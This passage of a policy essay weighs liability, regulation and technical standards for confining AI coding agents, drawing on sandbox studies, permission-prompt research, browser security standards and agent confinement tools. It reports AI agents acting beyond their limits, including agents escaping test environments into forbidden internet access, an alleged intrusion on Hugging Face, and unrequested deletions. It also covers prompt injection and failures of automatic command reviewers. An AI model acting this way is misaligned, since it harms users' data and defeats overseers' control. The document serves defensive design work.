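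But that calculation assumes that model developers pay for the harm at all. If they don't, their incentive to prevent it comes mainly from customers and reputation, and a duty on vendors could weaken that incentive by letting developers blame the vendors.

The law could require the vendor to maintain the barrier and the model developer to train its model with care, but these joint duties work only if the law divides responsibility in the right way. Suppose a model developer could prevent $100m of harm by spending $60m. If the developer and the vendor each had to pay half of every loss, the developer would save only $50m and would not spend the money. Spending the $60m would be worthwhile if each party had its own standard of care and a careless developer had to pay the whole loss when the vendor had met its standard.

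Many legal systems also allow an injured person to collect full compensation from any one of the responsible parties, who can then claim shares from the others. This protects a victim when a small agent developer has gone bankrupt. But it could also make Microsoft or Apple pay for a failure that was mostly somebody else's, simply because they have the money.

### Liability or regulation

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, compared liability, which makes companies pay for harm after it occurs, with regulation, which sets safety rules in advance. He argued that liability works better when companies know more about their risks than a regulator does, and that it costs less to administer because courts act only when harm occurs. Regulation works better when a company could not afford to pay for the harm it causes, or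 would probably escape a lawsuit. Shavell concluded that combining the two often works best.

Agent developers know more than regulators about what their agents need to access. Liability looks suitable for deletions by the largest companies' agents, since OpenAI, for example, could afford to compensate many users for lost files. But a start-up with two employees could not pay, and many victims of leaks would never know they had a claim. Even the Australian government did not learn of the June breach until September, when OpenAI emailed a public tip-off address.

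This weakens the case for a vendor duty. Lawsuits work worst for leaks, so the case for regulation is strongest there, but a sandbox also helps least with leaks if the task needs the secret. A sandbox prevents deletions best, but liability might persuade large agent developers to use one without any rule for vendors. A duty aimed at small developers' agents would avoid some of this difficulty, because suing those developers would not be worthwhile for their users.

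### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion. Alabama's attorney general had announced in August that the state had issued a subpoena over the same incident (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

In *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta sues OpenAI under the state's law against unfair and deceptive business practices and under public nuisance, a doctrine that lets the state act against a danger to the community. He alleges that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. He also alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.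 Bonta wants the court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices, Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit seemed to single the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

The court has not decided any of this, but OpenAI's own account gives Bonta some support on foreseeability. OpenAI acknowledges that an internal team saw an agent gain forbidden internet access in late May, although the leaders who handled a related security problem in July did not grasp how serious it was. Under Hand's formula, such a warning raises the probability of harm that a careful company should have assumed.

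Bonta also argues that governments, businesses and individuals should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. Calabresi's principle could lead to a different result, because Hugging Face might conceivably have fixed the flaws in its systems for less than OpenAI would have had to spend on containment, which would make the victim the cheaper avoider. Bonta thinks whoever creates a danger should pay to control it, and many people would find that fairer even where it costs more. The suit is aimed at the company that ran the agents, and the complaint names two OpenAI entities and 100 unidentified defendants but no operating system vendor.

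### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's revised rules reach further because they can apply to anyone who makes defective software. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in a data centre. DataGuidance's *EU* notes that software developers, including those who develop AI systems, count as manufacturers. According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date.

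An injured person has to prove only that the product was defective and caused the damage, not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive covers the destruction of personal data as well as injury and damage to property. If an agent sold in 2027 wiped a home user's photographs, the user could therefore claim against its developer, and a clause in the licence could not remove that right. Courts may also presume a defect when technical complexity makes it too hard to prove, which matters when the evidence is hard to extract from a model.

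If the user had switched the sandbox off, a court could reduce or refuse compensation because of the user's own fault. It might also treat a full-access mode that is too easy to turn on as a defect. The developer would owe the user no less if an attacker had contributed to the harm by planting instructions in a web page.

Operating systems are products too, but a claim against the vendor looks difficult. Windows and macOS have always let programs with the user's authority delete files, and few people would call that a defect. A claim would be easier if a flaw let an agent escape a sandbox the vendor had promised. Microsoft could also be liable for a toolkit such as MXC if a defect in it made an agent defective, because the directive covers the makers of components. Expectations may rise as confinement becomes common, although the directive does not allow a court to find a product defective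 merely because a better one exists. Separate security requirements, such as those in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, can also affect what a court expects.

The directive has large gaps for agents. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a business, so Debian's volunteers would generally owe nothing. It compensates people but not companies, and it excludes data used for professional purposes. So PocketOS could not have claimed for its deleted database, nor could the owner of the online shop have claimed for the checkout page that an agent ruined. A leak of private information is not by itself grounds for a claim either. The directive therefore gives agent developers a strong reason to prevent the loss of a family's photographs, but much less reason to protect the customer records that an attacker would want to steal.

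## What phone permissions achieved and where they failed

Apple and Google made every phone app run in a sandbox without any law requiring it. On desktop computers, vendors mostly let developers choose, and most developers chose not to sandbox their apps. Both outcomes bear on premise 4, the claim that unless vendors are obliged to provide confinement, they will not supply it well enough or people will not use it well enough.

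### One sandbox for every app

According to *Detection of App Collusion Potential Using Logic Programming* (2017), Android gives each app a separate user account to keep it out of other apps' files, and since Android 4.4 SELinux labels have also enforced this separation. To use the camera or read the contact list, an app has to call a system function, and the call fails unless the app holds the matching permission. *Evolution of Android's Permission-based Security Model and Challenges* (2026) calls this multi-party consent, meaning that Android allows an action only if the user, the developer and the platform all agree to it.

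Developers list the permissions their app may request in a file that comes with it. Android automatically grants the ones it treats as harmless and asks the user about the sensitive ones. Before Google released version 6.0 in 2015, Android asked at installation, and the user could only accept the whole list or cancel. Android now asks while the app is running, as the iPhone already did, so a user can refuse access to contacts and still keep the app.

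Apple also reviews apps before it offers them. For the Mac App Store, it examines the permissions an app declares, and the developer may have to justify in writing any permission the app has no obvious reason to need (Blochberger, Rieck and colleagues, *State of the Sandbox*, 2019).

Apple could insist on all this because its store was the only way to install an iPhone app. Android users could also get apps from other stores, such as Amazon's, but Google controlled the operating system, which sandboxed apps wherever they came from. A vendor can therefore make confinement compulsory without deciding which programs people may install. Many desktop owners would probably reject anything stricter. Neither company had older phone apps that confinement would break, which made the decision far easier than it would be on Windows.

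### Where developers had a choice

Because Apple requires its App Sandbox only in the Mac App Store, Blochberger and colleagues could compare apps that had to use it with apps that did not have to. They collected 8,366 free apps from Apple's store and 4,672 from MacUpdate, an independent download site. They launched each app, waited about 30 seconds and checked with macOS whether it was running in a sandbox. In *R+R*, Pastukhova, Synytsia and Stulova repeated the test in 2024 and added open-source apps.

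| Source of Mac apps | Sandbox compulsory? | Sandboxed in 2019 study | Sandboxed in 2024 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mac App Store | Yes | 93.5% | 99.1% |
| MacUpdate | No | 10.9% | 26.1% |
| Open-source collections | No | Not tested | 17.8% |

Almost all the unsandboxed store apps in 2019 predated Apple's rule. Of the 173 apps available both in the store and elsewhere, 94 had a sandbox only in the store version, so their developers had built a confined version but still offered an unconfined one outside the store. Blochberger and colleagues cautioned that some of the unconfined versions may have been out of date or may have had features that the sandbox would block, but they concluded that Apple's enforcement was the main reason Mac apps used the sandbox.

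Voluntary use of confinement grew, which gives some support to people who expect it to spread without a law. But the 2024 figure for MacUpdate covers only 564 apps, because many others failed to launch or gave no clear result. Part of the rise may therefore reflect which apps could be tested. Even if the whole rise is real, almost three quarters of those 564 apps were unconfined more than eleven years after Apple's rule took effect.

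Developers have little reason to adopt the macOS sandbox voluntarily. It takes extra work and may mean losing features, and customers can't easily see that they are safer, because macOS shows whether an app is sandboxed only in a column of Activity Monitor that is hidden by default.

Adoption is even lower on open-source systems. *Sandboxing Adoption in Open Source Ecosystems* (Alhindi and Hallett, 2024) found calls to sandbox functions in the source code of 0.68% of packages on Debian, 0.62% on Fedora, 1.48% on OpenBSD and 0.14% on FreeBSD. No package used Landlock to build a sandbox. These figures understate the protection somewhat, because 17% to 45% of packages depended on another package that used a sandbox, sometimes only for a minor function.

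Alhindi and Hallett give two likely reasons for the low numbers. Each system has its own sandbox functions, so developers have to rewrite the sandbox for each one, and they often have to restructure their program to fit. Sandboxing tools are also difficult to use. *Playing in the Sandbox* (2025) observed seven developers who had already used seccomp, Linux's filter for system calls, as they tried to sandbox a program. Each took a different approach and reached a different solution. Seven is a small sample, but if experienced users can't agree on how to use a tool, most developers are unlikely to try. A simpler tool helps only a little. OpenBSD lets developers choose from a short list of broad permissions, and its share was the highest of the four at 1.48%.

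On Windows, Microsoft tried to move developers to confined apps and then retreated. The Register's *Microsoft rethinks the Windows application platform one more time* (2016) recounts how Windows 8 introduced a new kind of app that always ran in a sandbox. Microsoft seems to have hoped that these apps would gradually replace older programs and that it could then lock down Windows much as Apple had locked down the iPhone. Few developers wrote such apps, and users kept running the desktop programs they had Windows for. John Sheehan, a Microsoft engineer, said that the company had left 16 million existing programs behind, "And that was dumb." When Microsoft then let developers convert old programs for its store, it looked at confining them, but they would not run in a sandbox, so it left them unconfined.

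Developers still choose whether to confine their programs. According to Microsoft, most converted programs run with full trust by default, and AppContainer takes more work to configure. In 2023 Microsoft previewed a version of AppContainer for ordinary desktop programs. Sanfilippo (2023), in *Win32 App Isolation*, pointed out that developers had to package their programs specially to use it, so it could limit the damage from flaws in a legitimate program but would not stop a malicious one. He also described it as adding to a long and somewhat confusing list of Windows protections.

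Premise 4 looks right for ordinary desktop software, because vendors offered confinement for more than a decade and most developers did not use it. The case is weaker for agents, because these studies count programs rather than users. Firefox, which has a sandbox and millions of users, gets the same weight as a utility that almost nobody uses. A few companies make the most popular agents, so if those companies confined their agents by default, most users could be protected even if hundreds of small developers did nothing.

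Making a sandbox compulsory does not guarantee that it works, either. Blochberger and colleagues found six apps in Apple's store that had declared the sandbox but ran without it. macOS misread an invisible text-encoding marker at the start of each app's permissions file and skipped the sandbox. Any developer could have added the marker deliberately. The flaw was possible because macOS set up the sandbox inside the app's own process. On the iPhone, the kernel enforces the sandbox and stops any app that lacks one. Apple fixed the flaw, but a duty that required vendors only to have a rule, not to enforce it from outside the program, would not have covered it.

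### How many people read the requests

In 2011, Google did not review Android apps, so the permission list was the main warning against intrusive ones. That year, Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users for *Android Permissions*, recruiting them through advertisements inside apps. They also watched 25 other people install apps on their own phones in a coffee shop, telling them only that the study was about how people choose apps.

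In both groups, 17% of people looked at the permissions. Of the 24 people in the coffee shop whose attention the researchers could assess, ten did not know the permission list existed. Three others said they used to read it but had stopped. The researchers took this as a possible sign of fatigue, since about 90% of apps showed such a list.

Few people understood the permissions they were accepting. Each survey respondent answered three questions about what particular permissions allowed, and only 3% got all three right. An answer counted as right only if it included every correct option and no wrong ones, but about half the answers were at least partly right. Poor wording also misled people. Android listed the permission to make phone calls under the heading "Services that cost you money", and respondents were almost as likely to think it let an app charge their credit card as to think it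 let the app place calls.

Felt and colleagues did not consider the system a complete failure. A fifth of the people in the coffee shop could describe cancelling an installation because of an app's permissions, and some had learned about permissions from other users' reviews. An attentive minority might therefore protect other users by complaining publicly.

Android's permission list appeared before people had used the app, so they had little idea why it might need their location or contacts. In *Android Permissions Remystified*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015) investigated what people would refuse if they could see each request in context. They lent 36 people modified phones for a week and recorded 27 million data points about apps' use of protected information and functions. The phones sometimes took a screenshot when an app used one of twelve sensitive permissions. One screenshot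 was taken during a game of Solitaire, when Spotify, running in the background, requested a scan for nearby Wi-Fi networks.

At the end of the week, the researchers showed people their own screenshots. At least 80% would have blocked one or more requests, and overall they wanted to block more than a third. They objected mainly when the information seemed private or they could not see why the app needed it. But the phones recorded an average of about 107,000 events per person per day, so Android could not have shown a prompt for each one. Google's switch to prompts at the time of use gave people more context, but one answer still covers many later uses.

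*A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement* (Cao, Xia and colleagues, 2021) tested the newer prompts on a much larger scale. For 30 days, a research app on the phones of 1,719 people in ten countries recorded about 36,000 decisions to grant or refuse a permission. People were more than twice as likely to refuse a request they had not expected. They refused 15.4% of requests without an explanation from the app, but only 7.1% of requests with one. So run-time prompts lead to real decisions, at least when requests are rare enough to seem surprising.

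An app can gain people's consent by explaining why it wants their information, even if the explanation is false. Android's own prompt names the information but not the purpose or extent of its use, a gap that *Intent-Aware Permission Architecture* (2022) criticises. The app has to supply the reason, and Cao and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that a significant proportion of such explanations were wrong.

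Microsoft now plans to bring phone-style prompts to the desktop. Microsoft (2023) wrote of its new app isolation that developers must not pass security decisions to users through "cryptic security prompts". In February, Microsoft announced in *Strengthening Windows trust and security through User Transparency and Consent* (2026) that Windows would ask users before an app opened their files, camera or microphone, or installed other software they did not want. Users will be able to change their answers later, and Microsoft promises clear wording and a gradual introduction, with well-behaved older programs continuing to work. Clear wording would prevent mistakes like the one about credit cards, but it would do less to prevent fatigue from frequent prompts, and desktop programs open a great many files.

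### Asking about every command

A phone app's needs are roughly fixed when its developer publishes it. A weather app that needs the phone's location today will still need it next month. But a coding agent may work on an online shop in the morning and a set of accounts in the afternoon, and the permissions that suit one task may be wrong for the next. If at installation the user grants every permission the agent might need, the agent has ambient authority again, but if the agent asks each time, the user faces a stream of requests.

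The same permission can be right for one instruction and wrong for another. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example from the company's incident log, in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project's code). The agent tried to delete branches on a shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. A phone-style permission to manage branches would have allowed the agent to delete either.

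Until August 2026, Claude Code normally asked users for approval before it ran most commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests, compared with 93% in an earlier count. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that users weren't reading the requests. But when the agent presented a plan for a whole task, users rejected it 39% of the time. They had clearly read the plans they rejected, though they may have objected to the proposed work rather than to any danger.

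Many users had also arranged to receive fewer requests. By June 2026, 49.5% of those who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that approved some commands in advance. Anthropic counted 5% whose rules allowed any command, and another 43% whose rules allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests switched off. Some of these sessions may have run in containers, where switching them off is reasonable.

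Anthropic's experiment with plainly dangerous commands provides the clearest evidence of inattention. The 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through, the experimenters replaced the text of one request with a dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

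The testers were not working on their own code and had less to lose than a real user, and Anthropic was promoting the automatic review that it compared with them. These are good reasons not to treat the overall refusal rate of 13.6% as the rate in ordinary use. The decline in refusals during a session is harder to dismiss, because the testers had just as little to lose at the start. It also matches what some of Felt and colleagues' participants said about giving up on permission lists.

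Users of agents lack one protection that helped phone users. A careful person who spots an excessive permission can warn everyone else considering the same app. An agent's request to run a particular command usually concerns one person's task, so if that person doesn't read it, nobody else will.

Sandboxing can make many permission requests unnecessary. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, published in October 2025, reports that a sandbox for Claude Code cut permission requests by 84% in the company's internal use. Commands run without a request unless they would exceed the sandbox's limits. A reduction of that size would leave eight requests in a session that would have produced 50, so most people would probably stay more attentive. The remaining requests would also concern more unusual actions, which people should find easier to notice.

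The 84% figure comes from Anthropic's own staff, who may configure a sandbox better than most people. The company later described sandboxing as "safe but high-maintenance", because the user has to configure each new capability. The paid testers missed more than four in five dangerous commands even early in a session, so the sandbox's main benefit is that it blocks actions without relying on anyone's attention. However, Claude Code's users had to turn the sandbox on themselves, much as Mac developers outside Apple's store had to opt in to theirs.

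Anthropic has since also reduced its reliance on users' approval by making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans from August 2026. In Anthropic's original design, the AI model that reviews commands receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot lead it to a bad decision. A person who approves commands can be swayed by them, and a language model can produce a plausible reason for almost anything. If explanations halve refusals of phone permissions, they could easily do the same for agents' commands.

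In an early test, the automatic reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases of agents exceeding their instructions. It usually identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. A sandbox would have limited what a wrongly approved command could reach, even though it would have been no better at detecting the user's intentions. Anthropic itself has argued for fixed limits on an agent's files, network and execution instead of relying only on prompts or model training, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026).

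### The price of a compulsory sandbox

Experience with phones and Macs supports compulsory limits much more than consent. Nearly every app in the Mac App Store has a sandbox, while only a small minority of people read Android's permission lists. But high adoption doesn't prove that sandboxes reduce harm. Blochberger and colleagues give the example of a malicious messaging app with permission to read a user's contacts, which can upload the whole list without breaking any rule. An agent can similarly misuse a password that its task requires.

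The phone sandbox also works because an ordinary user cannot turn it off, which would be the hardest part to bring to a computer. A compulsory sandbox as strict as the iPhone's would rule out coding agents as they now work. Blochberger and colleagues accept that forcing developers to use a sandbox might be effective, but warn that it would limit their freedom to build sophisticated features. On a phone, the vendor sets the limits and so decides which features apps can offer.

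Microsoft plans a compromise, a "baseline" mode in which Windows will by default run only programs, services and drivers that are properly signed, meaning they carry digital proof of who made them. Users and administrators will be able to make exceptions for particular apps, and Microsoft says that people will remain free to install any app. This leaves the final decision with the computer's owner. But a signature does not limit what a program can reach, so this mode would not prevent accidents like the July deletions. Coding agents also build new programs as they work, and these will be unsigned unless someone arranges for a signature.

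A sandbox that is on by default but that the owner can switch off would be closer to what agents need. It would be weaker than the phone version because some people would switch it off, as many Claude Code users did with the approval requests. But those users were escaping constant interruptions, and a sandbox that removes most interruptions would give people less reason to switch it off. The user could choose the working folder at the start of each task, just as a Mac user gives a sandboxed app a file by opening it. People already seem willing to read a plan for a whole task, so the plan could include the list of folders and addresses. They would be much more likely to read the list there than in one of dozens of separate requests.

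## How browser makers agreed on common confinement rules

Most web pages contain scripts, so browsers routinely run programs written by strangers, often while the user's bank is open in another tab. Apple and Google could each impose a sandbox on their own phones, but no single company controls the web. Rival browser makers still came to enforce largely the same limits, though no law required it. If operating system vendors could do the same for agents, a voluntary standard might achieve much of what a legal duty is meant to.

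### Four limits on a web page

The oldest limit is the same-origin rule, which generally prevents a script from one origin from reading data that belongs to another. An origin is the combination of a scheme (such as https), a host name and a port number. If a user has an online shop open in one tab and a bank in another, a script on the shop's page can send a request to the bank's server, but the browser will not let it read the reply.

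In a browser, the address shows which site the data belongs to, so nobody has to write a policy to keep sites' data separate. Agents have no equivalent, because a file on a laptop doesn't show which task it belongs to.

Browsers also put pages from different sites into separate operating system processes. In 2018 researchers published Spectre and Meltdown, processor flaws that let a program read memory it shouldn't have been able to. If the shop and the bank shared a process, a script on the shop's page might use Spectre to read the bank's data without failing a same-origin check. Separate processes keep the script from reading that data. Chrome adopted this separation for most desktop users in 2018, and Firefox followed in 2021.

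Content Security Policy, or CSP, lets a site add its own restrictions. If the shop sends the rule `script-src 'self'` with a page, the browser loads scripts only from the shop's origin. CSP's main purpose is to stop cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a script into someone else's page, for instance by hiding it in a product review. The planted script runs with the shop's origin, so the same-origin rule does not stop it. Prompt injection is similar, since planted text gains the authority of whatever reads it.

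Permissions Policy controls browser features such as the camera and location. An online shop can set `camera=()` to switch off the camera for its page and anything embedded in it, including advertisements.

### Agreement without a statute

Netscape introduced the same-origin rule in 1995, but browser makers had no common written definition of an origin until 2011. Internet Explorer ignored the port number, so it treated two services on different ports of one server as a single origin while other browsers kept them apart. A developer who tested only in Firefox could fail to notice that the services were not separated for many users.

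Two organisations now write most of the rules. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) is a membership body whose standards include CSP and Permissions Policy. People from Apple, Mozilla and Opera founded WHATWG in 2004, and it maintains HTML, the language of web pages. In both, somebody publishes a draft, browser makers build trial versions and anyone can criticise the text in public. W3C looks for independent implementations before it approves a standard, and WHATWG generally wants support from at least two browser engines before it adds a feature. Separate implementations reveal ambiguities in the text when they produce different results.

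Browser makers also share a public collection of tests called web-platform-tests. A test for CSP might load a page whose policy forbids a certain script and check whether the script ran, regardless of how the browser blocks scripts.

Site developers supplied much of the pressure to agree. A shop whose checkout fails in Safari loses sales or has to pay for a workaround, and a browser that breaks popular sites loses users, who can install another in minutes. This pressure would be weaker on operating systems, since few people would replace a Mac because an agent's sandbox worked better on Windows. But OpenAI and Anthropic both maintain sandboxes for several systems and would save work if one policy ran on all of them, and only a few vendors would have to agree.

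Even with a shared process, agreement was slow. Mozilla released an early form of CSP in Firefox in 2011 under one header name, while Chrome and Safari used another, so a site had to send both to cover all three browsers. W3C published a stable draft in 2012, and Chrome and Firefox moved to the common name the next year. According to *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!* (Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues, 2016), support was still uneven in 2016. Chrome's engine supported all of version 2 and most of the draft of version 3, while Firefox and Safari's engine had only just completed version 2.

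One company's dominance can undermine the process. In the early 2000s Internet Explorer had over 90% of the market, many developers wrote sites to suit its quirks, and Microsoft let five years pass between versions 6 and 7. Today Chrome, Edge and Opera all use Google's Chromium engine, and the main alternatives are Apple's WebKit and Mozilla's Gecko. Having fewer engines makes agreement easier but leaves fewer independent checks on a specification.

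HTTP Archive's *Security*, a chapter of its 2025 survey of the web, found that mobile sites used Permissions Policy, a shared standard, most often to opt out of a feature that one browser maker had proposed. About 11.6% of the policies on these sites opted out of FLoC, Google's abandoned plan to group people for advertising by their browsing habits.

### Rules that most sites wrote badly

Weichselbaum and colleagues at Google searched the company's index of about 100 billion pages and found Content Security Policy (CSP) on 1,680,867 hosts, which used 26,011 distinct policies. Of the policies that tried to limit scripts, 94.68% were ineffective. Because many hosts used the same ineffective policies, CSP gave no protection against cross-site scripting on 99.34% of the hosts that had it.

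The browsers mostly enforced the policies as written. About 91% of the policies contained a setting that removed the protection outright, such as `unsafe-inline`, which allows scripts written directly into a page, including one hidden in a product review. Other policies restricted scripts but omitted a rule for plug-ins, so an attacker could run code through Flash.

Lists of trusted domains were a subtler problem, because they let in everything hosted on those domains. Of the 15 domains that sites most often trusted for scripts, 14 hosted something an attacker could exploit. Some returned data wrapped in a call to a function that the requester named, so an attacker could supply code in place of the name. The lists of permitted addresses for Antigravity and Salesforce's agent had the same weakness.

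Weichselbaum and colleagues concluded that nobody could realistically keep such a list secure for a complex application. They recommended a nonce, a random value used once, which the shop's server puts both in the policy and on each of its own scripts. The browser runs only scripts that carry the value, which someone writing a malicious review cannot guess. They also proposed `strict-dynamic`, a keyword that lets an approved script load others. An engineer at PayPal posted the paper to W3C's public security mailing list in September 2016, and Janc, one of its co-authors, argued there that the web needed stronger defences against such a common and damaging flaw. Browser makers adopted `strict-dynamic`.

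Site owners have been slower to adopt effective policies. HTTP Archive found CSP on 21.9% of sites in 2025, up from 18.5% a year earlier, but 92% of the policies with script rules included `unsafe-inline`. That figure overstates the exposure, because browsers ignore `unsafe-inline` in some policies that also use nonces. In June 2026 the monitoring company Report URI examined 170,057 policies from the million most popular sites. About 47% had `unsafe-inline`, 25% had nonces and 1.6% had `strict-dynamic` (*Ten years of web security*, 2026). Report URI's figure for `unsafe-inline` is lower partly because it also counted policies with no script rules. Neither survey repeated the 2016 tests, so the share of useless policies may have fallen considerably, but few sites use the recommended `strict-dynamic` keyword.

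A skilled team can make CSP work. According to Report URI's *Client-Side Security Reporting*, cross-site scripting fell from 30% of Google's payments for reported security flaws in 2018 to 4.1% in 2023 because the company adopted CSP. Report URI sells CSP monitoring, and Google made other changes in those years, so CSP may not explain the whole drop.

Report URI also found that over ten years, protections that an infrastructure provider could switch on for its customers spread steadily, while site owners mostly didn't finish setting up the ones they had to configure themselves. HTTP Archive's figures fit this pattern. More than 98% of mobile requests use encrypted connections, partly because browsers now try those first and often warn about unencrypted ones, but only 3.7% of mobile sites send a Permissions Policy. If an agent standard gave every developer a well-designed policy language and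 left the rest to them, most would probably leave their policies unfinished, as site owners did with CSP.

### What an agent standard would have to settle

Common rules first need a shared vocabulary for what they can limit. Folders and network addresses are obvious entries, but some sensible limits need more. Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) describe *ceLLMate*, a system for confining agents inside a browser. They consider a rule that an agent may check out a shopping basket only if it costs less than $50. An agent could obey that rule and still buy two baskets at $49 each, so ceLLMate can also count how often an action has happened. An operating system's vocabulary could hardly include baskets, but it might include the number of files a program may delete in a minute.

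Each word then needs an exact meaning. The standard has to specify whether an agent allowed to change the shop's repository may also delete the repository folder, and whether the permission follows a link from the repository to the folder where the developer keeps login keys. If two vendors treated links differently, as browser makers once did with port numbers, the same policy would protect the keys on one system and expose them on another. The standard also has to define what happens when policies overlap. Browsers that receive two CSPs for one page apply the stricter combination, and operating systems could do the same for an agent subject to rules from both its user and an employer.

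Browser standards often allow access when no rule forbids it. Permissions Policy, for example, allows a feature unless the site restricts it, presumably because old pages would otherwise stop working. An agent standard could instead deny access to any folder or address that the policy doesn't list, but the old compilers and build tools that agents run would then need long lists of exceptions.

Systems also need a default for handling mistyped rules. Sites can use the Clear-Site-Data header to make a browser erase stored data, for instance when someone logs out. HTTP Archive found that 58% of the header's uses on mobile had one of three values that were invalid because they lacked quotation marks. The sites' owners presumably thought the header worked. A confined agent should not start if the system cannot interpret part of its policy.

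Content Security Policy (CSP) has a report-only mode, in which the browser reports what a policy would block without blocking it, so a site can find mistakes before they affect customers. An agent log would need to record at least the program, the file or address it tried to reach, the rule that applied and the result. It would also have to be stored where the agent cannot edit it. Docker already keeps audit logs of policy decisions for employers that use its agent sandboxes. Without a common format, an employer would have to learn a different log for each operating system it uses.

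Operating systems usually check permission when a program opens a file, so a program that already has the file open can keep reading it after the permission is revoked. A standard would have to state whether revoking access also closes open files and network connections. Closing them may make a build fail halfway through, but otherwise an agent could keep a connection open for hours after its user thought access had ended.

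Finally, conformance tests would check all of this on real systems. For the website policy, a test could try to write to the production configuration through the agent's file tool, a typed command, and a link in the repository, and all three attempts should fail. Another test could run a program that ignores the proxy settings and connects directly to an unlisted address. Codex's first Windows sandbox would have failed that test. The tests should also include work that must succeed, such as building the site, because a sandbox that blocked everything would pass all the others.

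### Standards for messages and standards for limits

Most of the standards work on agents concerns communication. The best-known result is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which gives agents a common way to find and call tools. Anthropic published it in 2024 and gave it to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, in December 2025, so it no longer belongs to a single AI company. A tool's publisher can use MCP to label the tool as read-only or destructive, but the label is only a hint, and a malicious publisher can label a destructive tool as read-only.

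Companies enforce confinement in the products they build around MCP. On Windows, Microsoft places a proxy between agents and its MCP connectors to handle consent, auditing and containment. GitHub's *MCP Gateway Specification* does not support running a tool server as a plain command outside a container. These rules apply only to each company's own product, so a developer cannot assume that a tool reached through MCP is confined.

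WebMCP applies a related idea to web pages. A shop could offer a function such as "add to basket" so that an agent needn't find and click the button. Brosset (2026) stresses in *WebMCP updates, clarifications, and next steps* that Microsoft and Google are developing it together through W3C. Chrome had a test version by February 2026, according to notes by dsebastien, who expected Edge to follow and listed other browsers as undecided. Chrome and Edge share an engine, so support from both would not amount to two independent implementations.

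W3C also hosts several community groups on agents, which anyone may join and whose specifications are not W3C standards. The scope of its *AI Agent Protocol Community Group* covers communication between agents, identity and descriptions of what an agent can do. A group proposed in March 2026 comes closer to setting limits on agents. As W3C (2026) describes it, sites would publish machine-readable rules on what agents may do there and when a person must be involved. But publishing a rule does not enforce it, and some web crawlers already ignore robots.txt. W3C's wider work on agents is at an early stage. Its February workshop on voice agents identified eight gaps in standards. PPC Land's *W3C and GS1 open call for e-commerce AI agents workshop in Zurich* names interoperability, privacy, accessibility and control of false answers as the areas, but not confinement.

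MXC standardises limits through one policy format for Windows, macOS and Linux. But it is much less of a shared standard than CSP, because Microsoft writes both the format and its only known implementation. If Apple or a Linux distributor built its own version from the published format, the two implementations could be tested against each other, as browser engines are.

ceLLMate also standardises limits, this time on websites. Meng and colleagues first tried stopping a browser agent from navigating to the site Hacker News, but the agent got there through a search engine. Rules about clicks would be no better, as the same spot on the screen can mean "read" on one page and "delete" on another. They therefore check the requests that the browser sends to a site's server. Each site would publish an "agent sitemap" that matches requests to actions, such as viewing a basket or placing an order.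 A language model chooses which actions the user's task needs, the user confirms the list, and a browser extension blocks the rest.

In a test on the code-hosting service GitLab, the researchers assumed that an attacker had full control of an agent that was allowed only to read and write issues (entries in a project's list of problems). The attacker tried 12 other actions, such as deleting a project or creating an access token, and ceLLMate blocked all of them. ceLLMate increased page-loading time by 7% to 15%. The language models chose exactly the right permissions in at least 94% of tasks in every category, though one model confused a wish list with a shopping basket.

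The test used only attacks that needed forbidden actions. ceLLMate would not stop an agent from posting a secret in a comment if the task allowed comments. It also depends on site developers to write the sitemaps, and when a sitemap is incomplete or wrong, the agent has only the protection it had before. Meng and colleagues argue that site developers have the skill and the incentive to do this well, and cite CSP as a precedent, but CSP's record is a reason to doubt that argument.

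| Project | Standardises communication | Standardises limits | What enforces the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | Yes | Only labels for tools | Separate software, such as Microsoft's proxy |
| WebMCP | Yes | Only the choice of functions a site offers | The site, for those functions |
| AI Agent Protocol group | Yes | No | Nothing |
| W3C group on rules for agents | Partly | Yes, as published rules | Undecided |
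| MXC | No | Yes, on files, networks and the screen | The operating system |
| ceLLMate | No | Yes, on actions at websites | A browser extension |

Neither kind of limit can replace the other. Meng and colleagues note that an operating system could also block the requests, with more authority than an extension, but only coarsely. A kernel can cut off GitLab altogether, but allowing comments while forbidding access tokens requires software that can interpret GitLab's requests, which in practice would be the browser.

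### Whether it is too early

The case against standardising now is that nobody knows which design will win. InfoQ's *Windows Platform Security and the Race to Secure AI Agents* surveyed MXC, NVIDIA's OpenShell, small virtual machines in the cloud and several Linux projects, and found "no single dominant platform security model for AI agents yet". Changing MXC's wording between August and October would have been harder if other vendors had already adopted the August version as a standard.

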